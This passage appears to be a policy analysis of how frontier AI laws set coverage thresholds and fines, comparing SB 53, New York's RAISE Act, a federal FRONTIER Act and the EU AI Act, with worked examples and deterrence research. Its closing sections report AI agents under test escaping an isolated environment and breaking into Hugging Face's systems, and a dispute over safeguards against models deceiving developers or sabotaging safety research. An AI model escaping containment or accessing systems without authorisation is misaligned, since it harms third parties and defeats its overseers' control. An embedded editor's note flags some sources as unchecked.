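The phone manufacturer shows why a legislature might want both parts of the test. If revenue alone were enough, any huge company that trained one frontier model would have to meet the same requirements as a specialist. But it is odd that the two-part test exempts the company best able to pay for a framework from writing one. A test based on spending alone would also exempt the manufacturer, but it would cover the laboratory with no sales.

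Spending is harder to measure than revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats them in its accounts. This prevents a developer from staying under a spending threshold by recording its chips as a long-term investment instead of an expense. The definition doesn't settle how to divide the cost of a data centre used both to train models and to serve customers.

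Another question is whether computing that a laboratory receives from an investor in exchange for shares counts as spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $700 million in cash and receives $400 million worth of computing this way. If the shares count as payment, it has spent $1.1 billion and passes the $1 billion spending test; otherwise, it falls $300 million short.

A draft federal statute by Ball relies instead on US accounting standards. It counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development, including data and staff, and leaves out some general overhead. This measure is closer to the figures a company already has, but the word "predominantly" could make a large difference for shared equipment. If a developer uses 60% of a $900 million data centre for research, a court might count all $900 million, whereas at 40% it might count nothing. Under the FRONTIER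 Act, a court could count $540 million in the first case and $360 million in the second.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the factors the department must consider can justify either. They include inflation, which is a reason to raise the dollar amounts, and more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

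### How long a growing developer stays below the line

Under the state laws, a developer's size depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing developer can still count as small long after it has become a big business. Suppose a laboratory starts selling in September 2026 and takes in $100 million a month. Its revenue for 2026 is $400 million, so no state can fine it under these acts during 2027, when it earns at least $1.2 billion. It first counts as large on 1 January 2028, sixteen months after its first sale. If it had started in July 2026, its revenue for that year would have been $600 million, and it would have counted as large a year earlier.

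The rule also covers a shrinking company for too long. A developer whose revenue falls from $600 million in 2027 to $100 million in 2028 remains liable until the end of 2028, though it may be running out of cash by then.

The delay has the modest advantage of giving a company time to prepare, but California and New York allow no extra time once the new year starts. A developer that passes $500 million in November should have its framework on its website by 1 January.

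Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's status is recalculated on the first day of each month, and a developer that becomes large has 90 days to publish a framework. Suppose a laboratory has already spent $1 billion and begins selling $10 million of services a month in January. Its revenue passes $50 million in June, so it becomes a large developer on 1 July and must publish its framework by the end of September. If its revenue stayed at $120 million a year, it would never reach the revenue threshold in the state laws.

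This seems better than the calendar-year rule, since the company has a definite period to comply and the state doesn't have to wait for the new year. The 36-month window also makes it harder for a company to drop out of coverage after one bad year. But a company near the threshold has to calculate its revenue every month.

### Foreign developers and corporate structure

A foreign developer can qualify as large in all three states, because neither the revenue nor the company has to be American. New York's act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such limit, and Morrison Foerster suggests it may reach developers outside California.

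Proving the case would be harder, because the attorney general has to show that the company's revenue was above $500 million, and a private company abroad may publish no accounts. If the state won, it would still have to collect the penalty. That is easier when a foreign company has American customers and bank accounts, but one that only releases its model's weights for anyone to download may have neither.

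The FRONTIER Act's spending test could have another gap. It counts amounts paid "in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese laboratory could argue that salaries paid to local staff and electricity from a local power company don't count. Its purchases of American chips probably would count. If it offered the model in the United States, it would still be in the lowest tier and have to report incidents.

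Companies could also try to restructure to stay under the revenue threshold. The affiliate rule stops the simplest version, in which a rich parent puts its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. But the rule depends on control, and the state acts don't say how much ownership amounts to control. If a technology company with $300 billion in revenue owns 30% of a laboratory with $200 million, the laboratory stays under the threshold unless the investor controls it in some other way. Under Ball's draft, owning 25% of the voting interests counts as control.

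Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate covers only companies connected through an intermediary, so it would include a parent that owns a laboratory through a holding company but not one that owns it directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the state definitions cover both direct and indirect control. A court might correct it, but Congress could do so more reliably by adding a few words.

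Training and sales could also be split between companies. Suppose one company trains a model and licenses it for $450 million a year to an independent company, which sells access for $900 million. The first company is below the revenue threshold. The second is above it but isn't a frontier developer, because it hasn't trained a model, so neither could owe a fine under the state acts. A developer is unlikely to give up half of its sales to avoid a $1 million fine, but companies might make such an arrangement for commercial reasons and avoid the fines by accident.

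### Whether companies will stay below the line

Companies sometimes stay small to avoid a rule. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor laws apply once a company has 50 employees. These include requirements to set up a works council and to follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. Without a threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. The data instead contain more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer just above.

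The economists used this pattern to estimate what the laws cost. In their model, better managers run larger firms. The laws make labor more expensive from the fiftieth employee onwards, so some managers who would have run slightly larger firms stop at 49. Those with much larger firms accept the cost but employ fewer people than they otherwise would. The economists estimated from the size of these changes that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. The total loss was 3.4% of GDP in their main case, in which French wages can't adjust fully, and 1.3% with fully flexible wages.

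It makes sense for a firm to stop at 49 employees. By doing so, it avoids a 2.3% tax on the wages of 50 employees, which equals slightly more than one employee's wages, and gives up only the profit it would have made from the fiftieth employee.

A developer near $500 million in revenue has much more to lose by staying small. Suppose the duties of a large developer cost $5 million a year, and the company makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. It would gain by turning customers away only if its revenue would otherwise have been between $500 million and $510 million. If its revenue is growing by 50% a year, the chance of landing in that range in its first year above the threshold is only about one in twenty. Even then, it would save at most $5 million, once, and might lose customers for good.

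Changing the date of a sale is much cheaper. A developer that expects to end the year with $505 million in revenue could arrange for a $6 million contract to begin in January instead of December. It would then finish at $499 million and stay below the threshold for another year. Economists have detected threshold avoidance in France from a cluster of firms just below the cutoff, but they had data on thousands of firms. There are too few frontier developers for that method to work here.

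The spending tests may be easier to avoid than the revenue line, because a company can stay under $1 billion in spending without turning away customers. It can describe some of its engineers as product staff, or rent out part of a data centre that it would have used for training. A company also gains more by staying under the line in the FRONTIER Act, since crossing it brings an annual audit as well as a framework. A laboratory that needs the computing power to keep up with its rivals still probably won't cut its research to avoid an audit, but it has a strong incentive to classify less of its spending as research.

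<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the Carnegie paper, Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, Heim and Koessler, Hooker, Garicano and colleagues, and the details of SSI's plans and funding were not among the pages. They come from general knowledge and need checking, as do Stanford's revenue and the scope of California's unfair competition law. -->

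## The same violation under each rule

Three hypothetical developers illustrate how much the maximum fine for one violation can vary. Each has trained one frontier model and released it in California, New York and the EU. Each then leaves its required safety document unpublished for 30 days, and none has broken the law before.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Spending on models over three years | Cost of training compute |
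|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | $1.2 billion | $140 million |
| B | $600 million | $1.5 billion | $280 million |
| C | $40 billion | $30 billion | $700 million |

A gives its model away and lives on investors' money. None of the three has affiliates, and one euro equals one dollar throughout.

### The maximum fines

The table shows the maximum penalty for a first violation. Where the law sets a higher maximum for a repeat violation, a second figure gives the maximum for another 30-day failure.

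| Law or bill | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, if its harm condition is met | $14 million; repeat $42 million | $28 million; repeat $84 million | $70 million; repeat $210 million |
| SB 53 | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | None | $1 million; repeat $3 million | $1 million; repeat $3 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | $30 million; repeat $90 million | $30 million; repeat $90 million | $30 million; repeat $90 million |
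| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $15 million | $18 million | $1.2 billion |

The SB 1047 figures are 10% and 30% of each developer's training cost. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the penalty clause that sets these percentages. Without harm or an imminent threat, the percentage fine is zero for all three developers.

For California and New York, the table applies the caps in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and counts the missing document as one violation. A owes nothing in either state because it has no revenue.

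Developer A would have faced a fine under New York's original RAISE Act, because its single training run met the $100 million compute test in the New York State Senate's text of that version. The maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million for all three developers. The amendment cut that maximum to $1 million for B and C and removed the fine for A.

RAISE Act 2.0 would cover A, B and C, since each has spent more than $1 billion in three years. Like PYMNTS, the table treats 30 days as one long violation. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* gives the same daily amounts and reports that the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee at the start of November. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would also reach $30 million for B and C. A would not have to write a framework under that bill, so it would owe nothing for a missing one, but it would owe up to $30 million for a missing transparency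 report.

In the EU, 3% of turnover sets the maximum for B and C, and A faces the fixed sum of €15 million.

All of these figures are maximums, and the actual fines could be much lower. A judge in California could fine C $20,000 for the missing document, and the European Commission could impose a tiny fraction of $1.2 billion for a month's delay.

### The conduct behind each fine

Failing to produce the document violates a different duty under each law. SB 1047 required a safety protocol before training began, the state laws require a framework for the company's frontier models, and the EU requires documentation from providers of general-purpose models. A small change in the facts can therefore remove some of the fines but not others.

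Suppose C publishes every document on time but releases a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. SB 1047 banned such a release, so C could have owed up to $70 million if the threat was imminent. New York's original act also barred a developer from releasing a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act* explains. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no such ban, so C would owe a penalty, of up to $1 million, only if the release broke a promise in C's own framework or C had lied about the risk.

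The gap is similar if C neglects its security and thieves copy the model's weights. SB 1047 would have allowed the $70 million fine even if the theft hurt nobody. Under the New York State Senate's text of the amended act, C would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury or caused harm from a catastrophic risk. C's maximum fine is again likely to be $1 million, for failing to follow the security practices in its framework.

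RAISE Act 2.0 would create duties that the other laws in the table lack. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that developers would have to tell the state every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated. If the daily fine applies to that duty, each of the three developers could be fined $30 million in New York for filing a report 30 days late, but would owe nothing under the other laws.

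A lapsed disclosure statement would cost B or C only $30,000 over the 30 days. Large developers in New York must renew these statements every two years and update them after a change of ownership, according to PolicyRisk.

The length of a violation can depend on which duty the developer breached. New York gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. If the missing document were a revised framework, a developer that published it on the thirtieth day would not have broken the law.

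### The fines next to revenue and spending

The next table compares the maximum penalty for a first violation with each developer's annual revenue and its spending over three years. A has no revenue, so only its spending appears.

| Law or bill | A, share of spending | B, share of revenue | B, share of spending | C, share of revenue | C, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 0.18% | 0.23% |
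| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | None | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.0025% | 0.0033% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | 2.5% | 5% | 2% | 0.075% | 0.1% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 1.3% | 3% | 1.2% | 3% | 4% |

Every law or bill here that sets a higher maximum fine for repeat violations sets it at three times the maximum for a first violation, so the fine's maximum share of revenue also triples. A repeat violation under RAISE Act 2.0 could cost B 15% of its annual revenue.

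SB 1047's maximum fine is small relative to C's size because it rises with the cost of one model. C's $700 million training run is about 2% of what C spent in three years, while B's run is 19% of its spending. A company that trains many models, or spends heavily on experiments and serving customers, therefore faces a smaller maximum fine relative to its size than a company that puts most of its money into one model.

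Under the EU rule, B and C pay the same share of their revenue, but C pays a larger share of its spending on models because it earns more in one year than it has spent on them in three. Whether 3% burdens B or C more depends on their profits, which neither measure shows.

### Gains that each fine could deter

The next table shows how much the developer would have to gain for the violation to be worth the risk, assuming a 20% chance that it has to pay the maximum penalty.

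| Law or bill | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $2.8 million; repeat $8.4 million | $5.6 million; repeat $16.8 million | $14 million; repeat $42 million |
| SB 53 | None | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | None | $0.2 million; repeat $0.6 million | $0.2 million; repeat $0.6 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | $6 million; repeat $18 million | $6 million; repeat $18 million | $6 million; repeat $18 million |
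| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $3 million | $3.6 million | $240 million |

If skipping an audit or a safety test saved each developer $2 million, then on these figures SB 1047, RAISE Act 2.0 and the EU rule would deter all three developers, while SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would deter none.

California and New York don't require an audit, so the $2 million saving would have to come from skipping something else, such as a test that the developer promised in its framework. SB 1047 did require an annual audit, but skipping it would rarely have met the harm condition. RAISE Act 2.0 would suit this violation best, because it would require an annual outside audit and the state would probably notice a missing one almost immediately. If detection were certain, the maximum daily fines would match the $2 million saving by the second day.

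Releasing a model one week earlier could be worth much more than the cost of an audit. A week's revenue is about $11.5 million for B and $769 million for C. If each company gained that much and had a 20% chance of having to pay the fine, no first-violation fine in the table would deter either one.

But a week's revenue overstates what a company gains by releasing a model a week early. C already sells other models, and customers would keep paying for them if the new one were delayed. C gains only the extra sales from the new model, and it has to spend part of that money on the computing needed to serve those customers. If the new model raises revenue by 10% and half of the increase is profit, the early release gains C about $38 million and B about $580,000. Both gains are smaller once we exclude customers who would have bought a week later anyway.

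Only the EU fine is large enough to deter C from a first violation that would gain it $38 million. SB 1047's fine for a repeat violation would barely be enough. The fines under SB 1047, RAISE Act 2.0 and the EU rule are all several times larger than needed to deter B. The $1 million state fine is too small to deter B at a 20% chance of having to pay it, but would be enough if that chance rose above 58%. It would not deter C even if the state caught every violation.

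The $38 million could also be too low. If a rival released its own model in the same week and won customers worth 1% of C's annual revenue, C might lose $200 million in profit over the following year. The EU maximum would still deter C from releasing early to avoid that loss, but only narrowly.

A probably gains from an early release even though it has no sales to bring forward, because it spends about $7.7 million a week and may need the release to persuade investors to fund it. If the whole company stood idle for a week, the delay would cost so much that no first-violation fine in the table could deter A from releasing early. The cost is likely to be lower, though, because much of the staff and computing could move on to the next model.

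The EU rule's advantage over the others depends heavily on whether the Commission is willing to impose large fines. In 2024 it fined Apple about 5% of the legal maximum. At that rate C would pay $60 million. With a 20% chance of being fined, that would deter C only if it stood to gain less than $12 million, so the early release would be profitable again.

By contrast, some of RAISE Act 2.0's deterrence would come from outside the fine. Fox-Sowell reports that the attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. If New York accounted for 4% of C's revenue and an order covered all of C's models, C would lose about $31 million in sales each week, slightly more than the maximum fine for the whole 30 days. For A, which has no sales to lose, the bigger threat would be the state's power to limit the computing A uses for training.

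### Changing one assumption at a time

The order of the rules matters more than the exact amounts, which would differ for other invented developers. Each row of the table changes one assumption and ranks the maximum fines for a first violation, in millions of dollars. "State laws" means SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | RAISE 2.0 30; EU 15; SB 1047 14; state laws 0 | RAISE 2.0 30; SB 1047 28; EU 18; state laws 1 | EU 1,200; SB 1047 70; RAISE 2.0 30; state laws 1 |
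| Three models, counted separately | RAISE 2.0 210; SB 1047 98; EU 15; state laws 0 | RAISE 2.0 210; SB 1047 196; EU 18; state laws 3 to 7 | EU 1,200; SB 1047 490; RAISE 2.0 210; state laws 3 to 7 |
| Compute prices halve | RAISE 2.0 30; EU 15; SB 1047 and state laws 0 | RAISE 2.0 30; EU 18; SB 1047 14; state laws 1 | EU 1,200; SB 1047 35; RAISE 2.0 30; state laws 1 |
| Revenue doubles | RAISE 2.0 30; EU 15; SB 1047 14; state laws 0 | EU 36; RAISE 2.0 30; SB 1047 28; state laws 1 | EU 2,400; SB 1047 70; RAISE 2.0 30; state laws 1 |

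The second row assumes that each developer has three equally expensive models and that a court counts one violation for each. If a law has a higher rate for later violations, that rate applies to the second and third. The EU figure stays the same, assuming one maximum covers all three models. If each model had its own maximum, the EU figures would triple, but the order would not change.

For C, the order stays the same under all three changes. C's revenue would have to fall below about $2.3 billion before SB 1047's formula produced a larger fine than the EU maximum for the $700 million model. The state-law fines also remain the lowest for every developer, though when compute prices halve, SB 1047's fine for A is also zero, like theirs.

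The ranking of the fines is much less stable for B. SB 1047 allows a larger fine than the EU rule at the original prices, but a smaller one if prices halve. If B's revenue grows past $1 billion, the EU maximum also exceeds the $30 million fine under RAISE Act 2.0. A fall in revenue could matter even more, because losing a sixth of its sales would bring B down to $500 million and free it from the state fines the following year.

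Halving compute prices affects A the most. Its training run would cost $70 million, below SB 1047's $100 million threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model. A 29% fall in prices would have been enough to have the same effect. SB 1047 would also have raised the threshold with consumer prices from 2026, so even a model whose training cost stayed the same could eventually have fallen below it.

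Cheaper compute could also take A out of the scope of RAISE Act 2.0, which covers only developers that spend more than $1 billion. If A spent at least a third of its $1.2 billion on compute, halving the price of compute would bring its total down to $1 billion or less. The EU's €15 million would then be the only fine in the table that still applied to A.

SB 1047's harm condition can change the order more than any of these assumptions. If the missing document does not meet that condition, SB 1047 falls below the state laws for B and C. Even with the 4% chance of paying from the earlier skipped-test example, SB 1047 could deter only violations that gain up to $2.8 million at C, less than half the figure for RAISE Act 2.0.

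The length of the violation matters only under RAISE Act 2.0, which sets a maximum of $1 million per day for a first violation. On the first day, B and C would face the same $1 million maximum as under the existing state laws. The total would exceed SB 1047's maximum after 14 days for A, 28 for B and 70 for C. C would face a larger maximum in New York than in the EU only if it left the document unpublished for more than three years.

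## Evidence on how companies respond to fines

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have paid a fine under a frontier AI law. Most evidence on whether such fines change company behavior therefore comes from other fields, where regulators have fined companies often enough for researchers to measure the response.

### A first fine and a larger fine

The most useful study, Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), used records from 1988 to 1996 on 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States. Each mill's permit limited two kinds of water pollution, and the mill had to report its own discharges every month. Shimshack and Ward estimated how a mill's chance of exceeding a limit changed after regulators fined, warned or inspected a mill in the same state. They accounted for each mill's size, the season, local economic conditions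 and how often regulators usually inspected and fined that mill.

Fines were rare and small. The records list 423 violations and 24 fines, or about one fine for every 18 violations. The average fine was $48,000 and the smallest was $500.

In the year after a mill was fined, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% on average across all mills in its state. It was still about 27% lower in the second year. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbours, and the difference could have been due to chance. Shimshack and Ward suggest that mills don't know how strict their regulator is, so they learn from how it treats others.

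The size of the fine mattered much less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations the following year by about 0.11%. If the same relationship held for bigger changes, doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7%, and tripling it, as New York does with its maximum for repeat violations, would reduce them by about 11%. By this measure, California would reduce violations more by collecting one fine under SB 53 than by raising the maximum to New York's level.

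These results concern fines that regulators actually imposed. A higher legal maximum could still have an effect of its own. Shimshack and Ward mention one study that found such an effect, by Sarah Stafford (2002), in which hazardous waste violations fell after a rule change raised the maximum penalty.

Probably little of the 64% is due to regulators fining mills after an unusually bad few months, when violations would have fallen anyway. In the data, a bad spell faded within about four months, while fines came more than five months after the violation on average. A more serious weakness is that the estimate rests on only 24 fines, from eight of the 23 authorities in the sample.

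Compliance is also harder to verify under frontier AI laws than under pollution permits. A mill is either above its limit or below it, and its monthly reports are fairly reliable because employees who falsify them can go to prison. A promise to carry out "appropriate" safety tests has neither a clear limit nor comparably reliable reports. The study also left out fines for paperwork errors, though such errors are a large part of what the state AI laws punish. Fines made violations less frequent but had no detectable effect on how far the remaining violations exceeded the limit. That is discouraging for AI, where one bad violation could matter more than a hundred late documents.

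### The chance of getting caught

The law required regulators to inspect each mill at least once a year. An additional inspection reduced violations over the following year, but by much less than an additional fine did, and the inspection's effect had mostly disappeared a year later. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

Inspections may still be important, because the study measures only the effect of adding one to a system that already had them. Regulators could not have fined anyone without the inspections and monthly reports. Frontier AI regulators start with far less monitoring, so their first few audits might achieve more than an extra inspection of a paper mill did.

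It is also hard to tell whether companies respond more to the likelihood of detection or to the size of the fine. *Certainty of Punishment*, a later study of environmental enforcement, points out that earlier work on regulatory compliance, including Shimshack and Ward's, estimated the two effects separately without formally comparing them. Becker's view that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity is therefore still plausible for companies, but there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests.

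A broader review offers even less support for fines. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime. The studies covered laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections), or several measures together. Of the single approaches, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Using several measures together also had a significant effect.

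The review and the paper-mill result can both be right, because an average over many kinds of punishment and crime can hide a strong effect in one industry. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't prove that there is none. Schell-Busey and colleagues, who wrote the review, complain that researchers define "corporate crime" inconsistently, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises such reviews, gives theirs a confidence rating of "Low".

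The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became enforceable in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services. In the week after the law became enforceable, the websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. Overall use had recovered by the end of 2018, but use of advertising suppliers, the category that regulators examined most closely, was still lower than before.

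The maximum fine was the same in December as in May, so it can't explain why website operators went back to their old suppliers. One plausible reason is that they expected strict enforcement, saw very little of it and relaxed, except where regulators were paying attention. That would fit the behaviour of the paper mills. But some operators may have found lawful ways to use the same suppliers over the summer.

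### What bad publicity costs

Defenders of a low maximum fine argue that publicity will provide the deterrence that the fine doesn't. Two studies co-written by Jonathan Karpoff suggest that whether it does depends on whom the violation hurts.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for false financial statements between 1978 and 2002. They added up the fall in each company's share price as news of the case came out, then subtracted the part that corrected the earlier inflated price and the part that reflected expected legal penalties. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and lenders would offer the company worse terms.

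Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and reputational losses were more than 7.5 times as large. A company that had inflated its market value by $100 million lost that $100 million when the truth came out. On average, it lost about $36 million more to expected legal penalties and $271 million to lost reputation.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied similar methods to 478 environmental violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies' market value also fell, but only by about as much as they had to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, so damage to their reputations added little or nothing to the loss.

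The likely reason for the difference is that false accounts hurt the people who do business with the company, which gives them a reason to distrust it. Pollution mostly hurts strangers, so customers can go on buying the same paper at the same price.

Frontier AI violations can harm a developer's customers or the general public. A developer that lies to business customers about whether a model passed its safety tests has deceived people who can take their money elsewhere, so publicity might cost it many times the $1 million fine. A developer whose poor security endangers the public is more like the polluter, and the fine matters more in that case because the company loses little extra from the reactions of investors and customers. Both studies show what companies lost after being caught, but neither measured deterrence directly, and a manager who doesn't expect to be caught may give that loss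 little thought.

The effect of GDPR fines on companies' market value seems closer to that of penalties for accounting fraud than for pollution. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, found that listed companies lost about 1% of their market value on average in the three days after a fine was announced. In almost all cases the loss was larger than the fine itself. The contrast with pollution may arise because the victims of a privacy violation are often the company's own users. But the sample was small, and investors may have been reacting to the cost of changing the business or to the prospect of further lawsuits. This kind of study can't be done for a developer without listed shares.

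### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. For the first four weeks they only counted how many parents arrived late to collect their children. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine.

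Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents didn't go back to arriving on time.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen lateness as imposing on a teacher's goodwill, but after the fine they saw it as buying extra childcare at a low price. They also consider another explanation, that parents had worried about an unspecified punishment until they learned from the fine how mild it was.

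Critics of small fines on large companies often cite this experiment, but ten day-care centres are weak evidence of how AI developers would respond. A developer that publishes its safety tests because responsible companies do so might come to see a $1 million fine as the cost of not publishing, but its situation differs from that of the parents. They knew the teachers personally, knew the centre would notice, and decided alone whether to be late. In a company, lawyers and managers make such decisions together, and they usually compare costs already. A company that loses a case to an attorney general may also face closer scrutiny of everything else it does, while a parent who pays the 10 shekels has no further trouble.

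The evidence from paper mills is a better guide, and it suggests the opposite, since some of the fines there were as low as $500. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Mills faced pollution limits and possible fines throughout the period Shimshack and Ward studied, so they learned from a fine that the regulator was stricter than they had thought. The day-care centres had no fine before the experiment, so parents may have concluded from the new one that the centres were more lenient than they had thought. If so, a first AI fine of $5,000 could be worse than no fine, because developers currently have to guess how severe California's courts will be.

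### What developers published in California

Companies were already writing safety frameworks before frontier AI laws took effect. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in response to SB 53. But Anthropic had said months earlier that the bill would require practices it already followed, so the new document is weak evidence that the fine changed how the company handles risk.

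Filings with the state are harder to assess because the state keeps them confidential. Developers send incident reports and risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027. Until then, the public can check whether a developer has posted its framework online but not whether it reported an incident on time.

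Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. An outside watchdog later made the first allegation of a violation after comparing two of OpenAI's public documents.

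### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

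OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

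A court would first have to decide what the framework required. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, it would then have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks unaided.

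If the state did win, the fine might be small. Releasing one model without one set of safeguards looks like a single violation, for which the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. Nolan writes that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on the severity and duration of the violation, but duration does not appear in SB 53's penalty clause.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced a case over the release since then. The episode shows why a developer that can be fined for breaking its framework would want the framework to be vague. OpenAI's main defence was that its promise could be read in more than one way, and SB 53 lets the company write that promise itself. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law requires a developer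 to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and not to violate it or lie about it.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California first sued over the conduct of a frontier model later in the year, relying on much older laws. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

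Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On the day of the subpoena, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

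Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company disclosed the attack. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

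The complaint makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first, under the state's unfair competition law, covers the unauthorised access and allegedly misleading statements about safety. The second is for public nuisance. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the maximum under the unfair competition law, rather than SB 53's fine of up to $1 million.

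At $2,500 per violation, the fine could be very small. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for each customer who received a misleading statement.

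The state probably had good reasons to accept the lower rate. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, but the reports about Hugging Face describe unauthorised access to computer systems. The unfair competition law doesn't have that limit, and it lets a judge order a company to change its practices, which SB 53's penalty clause does not. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments. The state also wants the company to give up any profit from the alleged misconduct, which could be far more than the fine.

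Bonta may later add claims under SB 53, or cite a breach of it as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition law. But so far, when California has responded to a serious incident, it has mainly sought remedies that SB 53 doesn't provide.

The case could also affect how much developers disclose. Much of the state's case depends on incidents that OpenAI reported itself. Hugging Face would have known about the July attack anyway, but the state might never have heard about many of the others. A rival with its own failed tests might therefore decide to share less. But Bonta's office also complains that OpenAI withheld details. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If a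 judge punishes the withholding more than the incidents, other companies would have a reason to disclose more.

### Whether the states can investigate

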